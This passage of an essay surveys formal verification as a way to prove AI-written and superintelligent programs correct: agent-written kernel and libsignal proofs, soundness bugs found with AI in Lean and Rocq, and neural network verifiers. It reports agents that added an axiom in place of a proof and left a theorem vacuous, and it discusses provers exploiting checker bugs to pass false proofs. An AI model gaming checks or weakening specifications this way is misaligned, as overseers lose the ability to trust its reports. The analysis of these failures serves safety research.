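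The structure of the proof also gave some protection against weak specifications. Most of the specifications describe individual functions and serve only as steps towards the final theorem. If an agent made one too weak, the proof of another function that relied on it would fail. The final theorem has no such protection, so people had to check it with great care, but they could be more relaxed about the thousands of statements beneath it. At one stage the agents recorded in their notes that the crash-safety theorem was vacuous, and the researchers learned this only when they asked whether the work was finished.

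Some of the direction could come from other agents. One agent spent about two days redesigning a difficult proof about the kernel's disk cache and found new problems with each design. The researchers asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the new plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent completed the proof in roughly two hours. People had to think of this arrangement, but they could presumably now build it into the tools.

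### Projects with less human help

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides the work more formally. People guide one agent as it writes the specifications, and a team of other agents then searches for proofs on its own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the specification that people approved. This should prevent the kind of quiet weakening that happened in the xv6 project.

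The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about the unmodified ARM machine code of libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Among other things, they proved forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. They also proved that a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has broken into it. These properties are much closer to what users want than the absence of crashes.

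The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel in 2009.

In an experiment from May 2026, described in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor. After receiving the requirements, the agent wrote the specifications, the program and the proofs without any help. It took less than 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which another tool translated into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 of its tests, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs produced no crashes.

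Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to find proofs automatically, and the agent did not finish in the same 30 minutes. Fang and Xiong suggest that Rocq helped because it shows exactly what remains to be proved after a failed attempt, whereas Dafny's verifier often just ran out of time. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only one task and one time limit.

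The interpreter's theorems are weaker than they sound. For example, one theorem states which address the processor goes to when it runs a jump instruction. Both the theorem and the interpreter use the same helper function to calculate that address, so if the agent had misunderstood the rule when writing the function, the theorem would still hold. A second theorem, that the address is always even, would catch only some such mistakes. An AI also wrote the 265 tests. The proof covers only the Rocq part of the interpreter and assumes that the translation into C++ is correct.

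The agent showed that it could very quickly produce a program, specification and proof that were consistent with each other. But the specification was only right if the agent had understood the requirements correctly. A person can check the specification of a processor instruction against the processor's manual, but there would be no such manual for a superintelligent program.

### Scaling up to ten million lines

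Suppose someone wrote a superintelligent program in ten million lines of readable code, fewer than a mainstream operating system has. The existing projects give some idea of how long the proof might be.

| Program | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | C code on one core | 200,000 | 23 per line of code |
| xv6 | Machine code on eight cores | 1.6 million | 240 per line of code, or 183 per instruction |
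| A binary from the OSS-Fuzz study | Machine code with one thread, no crashes | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |
| RISC-V interpreter | Rocq functions | 1,859, including the program | 0.65 per line of C++ |

The ratios differ for several reasons. The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, while a proof about machine code must handle individual instructions and memory addresses. When code runs on several cores, the proof must also cover every order in which their actions might interleave. Stronger properties also need longer proofs, which probably explains much of why xv6 needed more than five times as many lines per instruction as the OSS-Fuzz binary. The interpreter's ratio is low because its functions are simple and some of its theorems nearly repeat the code.

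A long proof is not necessarily a difficult one, because length also depends on style. People who write proofs by hand usually rely on automation that searches for the details, because it saves typing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their agents spell out the details, which makes a proof longer but faster to check.

Ten million lines of code would need 230 million lines of proof at seL4's ratio and 2.4 billion at xv6's. The lower figure is not much more than the 180 million lines that Claude wrote in a few weeks, and the higher one is about 13 times what Claude wrote. At that speed, 2.4 billion lines would take around a year. The amount of proof needed is therefore no longer a convincing reason to think that a program of this size can't be verified.

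The pace of the xv6 project gives a much longer estimate. Ten million lines is about 1,500 times the size of xv6, so at 102 days per kernel the work would take about 420 years. The estimates differ mainly because the OSS-Fuzz study consisted of many separate proofs, which agents could write at the same time, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another. A superintelligent program could resemble either. If its designers could divide it into 1,500 independent parts with clear specifications, 1,500 groups of agents could work on them in parallel. If every part depended on every other, the work could take far longer than 420 years.

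This is the same problem that made human effort grow with the square of a specification's size. By that rule, a specification 1,500 times as large needs more than two million times as many checks. Agents greatly reduce the effort each check takes, but not the number of checks. Good abstractions reduce that number, but finding them was the weakest skill of the agents in the xv6 project.

Agents can write single proofs much larger than the one for xv6. Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, largely by itself, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). But mathematicians had already published a proof of the theorem and developed the concepts it needs. Nobody has yet done that work for a program of ten million lines.

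Maintaining proofs now takes less work, as does writing them. For seL4, even a small change could take a person-year to verify. Whenever Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed xv6, instructions and addresses moved in the compiled binary, and an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Changing a specification that many proofs relied on was still slow. Each attempt took about an hour and often revealed only one new problem, so strengthening the specifications for the console theorem took many attempts.

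Proof checking also takes computing time, and agents have to wait for the result before trying again. Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept the proofs of different functions separate so that many computers or processor cores could check them at once. One agent studied Rocq's code to find out why some proofs were slow, and learned to avoid the steps responsible. These delays are engineering problems, and people know how to reduce them. The effort needed to decide what to prove, and to read the result closely enough to trust it, has fallen much less.

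### How far the forecast has come true

Keles thinks Kleppmann's forecast has already come true. He made a similar prediction in December 2025, and by November 2026 he could point to a wave of verification startups and to leading developers of AI coding tools who were discussing formal proofs. But hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't make him much more confident that it is correct, because people use the phrase for very different things and verified systems can still have bugs.

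Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a piece of Anthropic's software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), they agree that the bugs were real and that the method is excellent for finding them, and they object only to the conclusion that the software is now correct. A proof about a Lean description of a program can miss any bug that the description leaves out. The xv6 and Signal proofs avoid this gap because they are about the machine code itself, though they still depend on a model of the processor.

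The programmer Hansen (2026) doubts in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that better provers will be enough, even if AI can write every proof. Working engineers would have to know that verified code is possible and be comfortable enough with it to ask their AI tools for it. They would also need a way to verify code for everything from web browsers to embedded chips. Kleppmann partly anticipated this, since he expected culture to become the limiting factor once the technology worked.

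Slow adoption would matter less for a superintelligent program than for the software industry as a whole, because only the program's developer would need to be convinced. That developer could also afford far more computing power than an ordinary company. But the program would depend on operating systems, compilers and network equipment made by others, and any unverified part of these would remain in the trusted base. The developer could shrink that base by proving properties of machine code, as these teams did, or by replacing the underlying software with something small enough to verify.

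## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

If AI agents ever prove a superintelligent program correct, people will have to rely on a proof checker, because nobody is going to read 2.4 billion lines of proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which makes this reliance less risky.

Arithmetic has simple examples of the same difference. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, most people would have to try one candidate after another. To check the answer 83 × 97, they need a single multiplication, and it doesn't matter whether the answer came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. Formal proofs have the same advantage. A minimal proof checker might look like this:

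```
check(proof):
    for each line B in proof:
        if B is an axiom:                            go on to the next line
        if earlier lines are "A" and "if A then B":  go on to the next line
        otherwise:                                   reject the proof
    accept the proof
```

The checker only compares each line with the axioms and with earlier lines, so it doesn't have to model why the prover chose those lines. Checkers for modern mathematics have more rules, but a few thousand lines of code are enough. If such a checker works, people can know that a superintelligence's proof is valid even if they could never have found or followed it. The hope that people could oversee superhuman provers depends largely on this difference between checking a proof and finding or understanding one.

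### The regress of verifiers

The proof checker is also a program, so it may have bugs. A second program could verify it, but that program may have bugs too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that this regress never ends. Each further check raises the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100%. The chain usually ends with a person, and nobody knows how to verify a human brain. Yampolskiy concludes that artificial superintelligence is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

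Whoever or whatever checks a proof might make a mistake, so every program is "unverifiable" in the sense that some doubt always remains. In that sense the one-page proof of binary search is unverifiable, and so is every theorem in mathematics. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, nevertheless accepts that people can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe by examining its source code, although they might make a mistake in doing so. The possibility of such mistakes therefore can't be what stops people from verifying a superintelligent program. The obstacle would have to be something else, such as the program's size or the difficulty of specifying what it should do.

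Yampolskiy also wrote in 2016 that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". His later paper adds that anything short of complete safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at risk. Such stakes make small probabilities important, but if the chance that a checker had accepted a bad proof were one in a billion, other risks, such as a mistaken specification, would almost certainly be much larger. The regress shows that the chance is above zero, but not how large it is.

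The regress also becomes more manageable after the first step, because people can't check billions of lines of proof by hand but can read a checker of a few thousand lines. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989), a founder of AI research, argued that verifying a verifier may justify a great deal of human work, since it is a single program that many people would use. He also recommended using the verifier to check proofs about itself. He admitted that this wasn't conclusive, because a bug could make a verifier wrongly approve itself, but he thought such a bug was unlikely. This is reasonable for accidental bugs, but less so if somebody is looking for a bug of exactly that kind.

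### Physical machines and unread proofs

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that logic can establish facts about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs running on physical computers, which are subject to cause and effect. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is impossible even in theory.

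The article provoked angry letters. One of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), pointed out that all applied mathematics has the same gap between a model and the thing it represents. Engineers use geometry even though no physical line is perfectly straight. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know quite well how they work.

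Fetzer was right that a proof can't make us certain how a physical computer will behave, and this also applies to the computer that runs a proof checker. But random hardware faults are fairly easy to deal with. Suppose a fault makes the checker accept a bad proof in one run out of a billion. If the check is repeated on a second computer, and the faults are independent, the chance that both runs accept the proof is one in 10^18. Repeating the check doesn't help with a soundness bug, because the checker will make the same mistake every time.

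De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have discussed the proof, rewritten it in their own terms, generalized it and used the result elsewhere, not because of a formal proof. Proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that no real program would ever get that message.

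"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" made a good guess at the length of a formal proof. Its figure works out to 67 lines of proof per line of code, between the 23 for seL4 and the 240 for xv6. Its prediction about verification was wrong, since both kernels have been verified. The paper also underestimated how much a mechanical checker could add to human judgement. It describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results and then exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof. If both had written formal proofs, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of them.

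In formal verification, people still build trust through discussion, rewriting and testing, but they can do this for the proof checker instead of for each proof. A checker is short enough to read, and many people have a reason to care whether it works.

De Millo and colleagues also warned about overconfidence, which they called the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program first. A developer with a machine-checked proof about a superintelligent program might likewise be tempted to run the program without a sandbox or monitoring.

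### False proofs in Rocq and Lean

Nearly every major proof assistant has had soundness bugs, but for a long time they seldom did harm. Schmalz (2012) asked on an Isabelle mailing list how reliable Isabelle's core was. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, answered that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

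Paulson was talking about people who wanted to prove true theorems. They rarely run into soundness bugs, because most appear only with a bizarre definition that nobody would write by accident. Jason Rute (December 2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that AI systems might exploit Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. They might find a real soundness bug, or just slip in inconsistent assumptions before the theorem, which would make the theorem vacuous. He said this had been rare so far.

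Early in 2026, a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. The proofs about xv6 and the OSS-Fuzz libraries depend on Rocq, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because a soundness bug invalidates only proofs that use it. A proof that does use one establishes nothing, since anything follows from a contradiction.

Lean had similar trouble that summer. On 22 July its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported the bug. De Moura's *Postmortem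 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

The two checkers failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel translates certain complicated definitions into simpler ones, and in some cases it dropped part of the definition without checking it. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had a different bug that made it wrongly accept it. Nanoda's current version would have rejected the proof, because that bug had been fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. According to the postmortem, Kumar considers the timing a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

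More fixes followed in August and September. The table covers five of the faults. Comparator is the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and Lean4Lean is another checker.

| Fixed in 2026 | Where the fault was | Who found it | Whether other checks helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator was safe |
| 28 July | Kernel | Kumar and Gopinathan | Partly: comparator was vulnerable, but the latest nanoda was not |
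| 14 September | Kernel, whose answers could depend on the order of its questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, nanoda rejects the false proofs |
| 14 September | Kernel, which lacked a check | Selsam, with internal models | Partly: nanoda accepted the false proof, but Lean4Lean probably would not |
| 14 September | Runtime, where a 32-bit counter could overflow | Selsam, with internal models | Yes, checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe |

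Lean's notes on version 4.33.0 (2026), from 10 August, list three more soundness bugs and one possible one. With the five in the table, that makes at least eight in less than eight weeks. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the flaw behind it was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. The firm found the flaw while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

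At least some of these bugs had been in Lean for a long time, and AI made them much easier to find, so their discovery doesn't mean that Lean suddenly got worse. According to Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026), the three faults Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to someone who checks other people's proofs. Other proof assistants probably have undiscovered bugs too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz episode on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson writes that he isn't gloating, because Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and, for all he knows, someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

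### Fuzzing a verified program

Lean's runtime had already caused a problem in the spring. Ten AI agents, working on their own, had written a compression program called lean-zip and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on Gopinathan's blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip.

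He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, wouldn't stop early on the assumption that the code was perfect. He then asked it to attack what was left. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in other compression software. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two bugs outside the part the agents had verified. The more serious was in Lean's runtime. If a program tried to allocate an enormous block of memory, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and the total wrapped round to a tiny number. The program then received a tiny block and could write far past its end. This is the same kind of mistake as the one in binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

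The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It used the size listed in a file for its contents without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part.

The result fits the pattern from CompCert, where the faults were also outside the proved code. But Lean's proofs don't fully explain the result, because the language prevents most memory errors even in unverified code. A program written in Lean without any theorems might have done nearly as well. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, which the theorem about compression doesn't cover.

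The runtime bug matters for proof checking because Lean's official kernel uses the same runtime. Gopinathan's overflow damaged only the programs that triggered it. The overflowing counter that Selsam reported in September was worse because an attacker could use it to corrupt the kernel's memory on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel could then accept a false theorem even if its logic were flawless.

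### Independent and verified checkers

A bug in one checker does less harm if people check important proofs with several. Comparator allows this by exporting a proof as data and checking it in a separate process, which also keeps the prover's code away from the kernel. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it, so anyone who opens an untrusted file in the ordinary way lets the prover run code alongside the kernel. The bug from 22 July could be exploited only in that situation, and according to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), such code already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. However, Lean's *Comparator* page lists the second check, by nanoda, as optional, and without it only the official kernel checks the proof.

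Using a second proof checker worked well in 2026, but not perfectly. In July, a false proof had to exploit two bugs at once to get past both Lean and nanoda, and one of those bugs had already been fixed in a newer version. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026) therefore urge people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. In September, a false proof got past both checkers even with up-to-date versions. People who write the same kind of program separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, so two checkers together are easier to get past than their separate records suggest.

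Copying code between checkers makes shared bugs more likely. Lean4Lean is a checker written in Lean as part of an effort to prove formally that such a checker is correct. On 28 July it had the same bug as the official kernel, because its developers had ported that part of the code from the kernel. A completed proof that Lean4Lean accepts only valid proofs would have exposed the bug, since there is no valid proof that a faulty check is sound.

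Lean's developers also maintain a public suite of tests for checkers, with valid proofs to accept and invalid ones to reject, though it can test only for tricks that somebody has already thought of. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page gives the results for a checker that its author wrote from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. On two groups with 247 tests in all, kiota gave 242 correct answers, declined to answer five times and was never wrong. It took about 37 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but declined to judge a proof listed as "navier-stokes-euler". Declining is the safe way to fail, but it leaves one fewer check on the proof.

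A verified checker can rule out tricks that nobody has thought of. The con-leche kernel has a consistency proof, but the official kernel, which has had bugs, checked that proof. Other checkers can check it too. Kiota passed a test named con-leche, which appears to be this proof, in under three minutes. If the official kernel and kiota are both right about the proof, and set theory is consistent, con-leche's logic never accepts a contradiction. The unverified runtime beneath it is still a weakness, as the overflowing counter shows.

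### A prover that looks for bugs

Yampolskiy ended his 2016 paper by listing open questions, including whether someone could hack a verifier by hiding an attack in the proof it was checking. The false proofs of 2026 show that this is possible. De Moura expects more of them. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

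A checker's past record is much less informative when the prover is looking for bugs. Suppose a checker has a single bug, which affects one in a trillion of the proofs that honest provers write. After a million such proofs, the chance that the checker has accepted a false one is about one in a million. A prover that knows about the bug and wants to exploit it will succeed on the first attempt. Paulson's decades of experience with harmless bugs are therefore evidence only about honest provers.

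Extra checkers help less against a prover that searches for false proofs than against random errors. If errors occurred at random, each checker would multiply the chance of failure by a small number, so a few would be enough. A prover that searches can succeed if there is any false proof that every checker accepts, and it may combine several bugs in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did. A superintelligence could also study the checkers' source code far more thoroughly than any person has.

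An AI model could exploit a bug in the checker without being hostile, because developers train models to produce proofs that a checker accepts. If a valid proof would be extremely long, or if the theorem is false, a bug may be the easiest way to get a proof accepted. In the xv6 project, an agent that couldn't prove a function correct added an axiom instead. Rocq's list of axioms could reveal that, but it would not reveal a proof that exploited a soundness bug.

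People noticed the Collatz disproof because mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true, so somebody was bound to look for the trick. A false proof that a superintelligent program was safe would confirm what its developers hoped, so they would have to search for mistakes as hard as if it had contradicted their beliefs.

They would have several advantages in that search. The prover could deliver the proof as plain data, with no programs attached, to a computer it couldn't otherwise reach. People could also demand a proof in a much simpler logic than Lean's. Paulson asks in the title of his post why so much is in the kernel at all, and most of the soundness bugs of 2026 were in complicated features that a minimal checker wouldn't have. Proofs would become longer, perhaps enormously so. A superintelligence might write them easily, but the time needed to check them would limit how long they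 could be in practice.

People could also write new checkers after the prover had delivered its proof. The prover can't tailor a proof to code that doesn't exist yet, though it might guess which mistakes programmers are likely to make. AI systems that people already trust could attack the checkers beforehand, as OpenAI's models did with Lean. A checker of a few thousand lines has a limited number of bugs, and once people fix a bug, it stays fixed if the code doesn't otherwise change. After enough attacks and a proof of its soundness, a simple checker might well be the most reliable part of the trusted base. It would be harder to be sure of the hardware it runs on, since nobody has a complete description of everything a physical chip can do.

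After a soundness bug is repaired, people can rerun old proofs on the checker, as Brossard recommends, and any proof that relied on the bug will fail. Taking a few years to discover a false proof in pure mathematics would do little damage. But developers might discover a false proof about a superintelligent program only after the program had been running for months, so they would have to finish attacking and repairing the checkers before they switched it on.

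## Whether a trained neural network can be verified

The proofs described so far are about programs that people or AI agents wrote as code, but today's strongest AI systems are trained neural networks. Training determines a network's weights (also called parameters), so a verifier has no programmer's reasoning about them to follow line by line.

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves others unchanged. One pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise, but verification is difficult because there are so many possible inputs.

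### What people prove about networks

The property most often proved about a network is local robustness. Take a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255, which the network labels "cat". The theorem might be that the label stays the same when each number changes by up to 2. This covers more than 10^2,000 images, too many for anyone to test.

The theorem falls far short of proving that a system is safe. If the network has mistaken a dog for a cat, the theorem guarantees that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical images. The theorem also covers only the images close to one particular image. Proving it for 10,000 test images proves nothing about a new picture, unless that picture is almost identical to one of them.

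Networks with few inputs allow broader theorems. ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions, uses 45 networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommends a turn. A theorem about one of these networks can cover a whole range of encounters.

### Exact search

A very small network is enough to show how the methods work. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, are between 0 and 1, and it has two hidden units:

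```
h1 := ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 := ReLU(x2 - x1)
y  := h1 + h2
```

The output y is the distance between the inputs, so it can never be more than 1. Suppose that this is the specification.

An exact method treats each ReLU as either on (passing its total through) or off (giving 0). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. This network has four patterns. If only h1 is on, y is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If only h2 is on, y is x2 − x1, also at most 1. If both are off, y is 0, and they can't both be on. The specification therefore holds.

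A network with n units has 2^n possible patterns of active and inactive units. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Verifiers can skip most of them, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World*. No known method is fast for every network, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly.

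One of those problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "a or b or not c". A network can represent it as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

1. For each condition, the network computes a score. For "a or b or not c" the score is 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise.
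2. The first output adds up the scores. It equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold.
3. Inputs may also be fractions, so for each input x the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive for anything in between. The second output adds these up.

The claim to verify is that the first output never reaches the number of conditions while the second is 0. This claim is false exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

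### Interval bounds, and branch and bound

Interval bounds take much less computation. The verifier calculates a lower and upper bound on each unit's value, one layer at a time. In the small network, x1 − x2 is between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 1, and their sum is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1, because the calculation leaves out that h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs and can't both be large.

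The bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose a second stage computes the distance between y and x2 in the same way, and each later stage computes the distance between the two most recent results. The distance between two numbers from 0 to 1 is also from 0 to 1, so the true maximum is always 1. But the verifier's upper bound on y is 2, so in the second stage its upper bounds on the two new units are 2 and 1, and its bound on their sum is 3. In the third stage, the bound on the sum is 3 + 2 = 5.

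| Stages | True maximum | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 144 |

Branch and bound combines the two methods. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again on each. For the one-stage network, it could split the inputs into those where x1 is at least x2 and the rest. In the first case, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The second case is the same with the units exchanged, so two quick calculations complete the proof. But each split can double the number of cases, so a hard problem may still take exponentially long.

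The best verifiers also replace the fixed limits with linear ones, such as "h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2", which keep some information about shared inputs. Graphics processors can calculate limits for many cases at once.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in an international competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182.

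| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controlled drone is stable | 80 of 80 (12 false) |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 (662 false) |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turn advice | 186 of 186 (47 false) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 |
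| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 (33 false) |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels doesn't alter the label | 18 of 18 |

The 94% depends on which problems people submitted. Some submitters deliberately left out the easy cases, and most time limits were a few minutes or less. Still, the ACAS Xu results show progress. The original verification of those networks took up to several days per problem and sometimes didn't finish, whereas three tools now solve all 186 problems in less than two minutes each.

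Many of the properties were false. The sentence classifiers are meant to recognize, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. In 61% of the problems, the verifier found a point near a sentence's rewordings that the network classified differently, although not every such point corresponds to a real sentence.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but accuracy seems to fall as the guarantee gets stronger. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to tolerate changes of 2 steps out of 255, labelled 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and a verifier could guarantee the correct label for 66%. For a classifier of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

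Eight of the 13 verifiers also made mistakes, either giving a wrong answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. Agate made 955 such mistakes, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94, and the winner made one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

More mistakes may have gone undetected. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, a tool that came tenth, reported proving all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. But the people who set those problems had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples they could find, so the competition provides little evidence about whether ACT was right.

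The tools don't produce proofs that a small, separate program could check, so anyone who relies on a verifier's answer has to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues make checkable proofs a long-term goal. In the meantime, AI may help build better tools. Two researchers had Claude Code write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months, mostly with Opus 4.8. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

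### How far these sizes are from frontier models

In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, called a model with a few billion parameters "very small". Such a model is more than 20 times as large as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but a model with a trillion parameters would be about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16. The competition's vision transformers are a fairer comparison, because language models are transformers too. A trillion-parameter model would be 13 million times as large as the larger of the two vision transformers, and the winner failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems about them.

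A few researchers have proved narrow properties of language models. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that adding any further text, up to some length, doesn't change the output. They tested it on a one-layer transformer.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied formal verification to attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Attention heads determine which earlier words the model draws on. Earlier researchers had assigned two of these heads the same role, detecting repeated names. Under small changes to the input, one head provably kept its focus on the same word in all 60 test sentences, while the other provably did so in only one.

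The changes were tiny, though. In the calibration by Zhang and colleagues, changes of a similar size were 3% to 7% as large as the change from replacing a word (or word fragment) with its nearest neighbour, so the theorem doesn't cover even a one-word edit. Their results for deeper layers also aren't fully proven, because they depend on an error estimate obtained by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor.

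### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the network people run is slightly different. Szász and colleagues give two examples:

- In the common single-precision format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes to 0, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. In double precision the answer is 1.
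- In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0 if the computer rounds down, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1.

Graphics processors split up long sums and may add the parts in a different order each time. Because each addition is rounded, the order can change the total, so the same network can give different answers to the same input. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved well in exact arithmetic but differently on certain hardware or software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

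Treating a network's numbers as real numbers repeats the mistake in Bentley's proof of binary search, which treated integers as unbounded. The mistake is harder to repair in a neural network. A theorem with a wide enough safety margin would still hold after rounding, but someone would have to prove that the margin is wide enough for every order of addition the hardware might use. Developers could instead fix the order, which may slow the network down, or use fixed-point numbers, whose rounding errors are easier to bound.

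Verifying the code that runs the network would not be enough. A project such as Keystone could show that the code computes a certain floating-point function, but the theorem about the network would then have to be about that same function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that general software verifiers can in principle check such code directly but don't scale well to large networks, while specialized verifiers can handle more than a million units by ignoring the details of the floating-point code.

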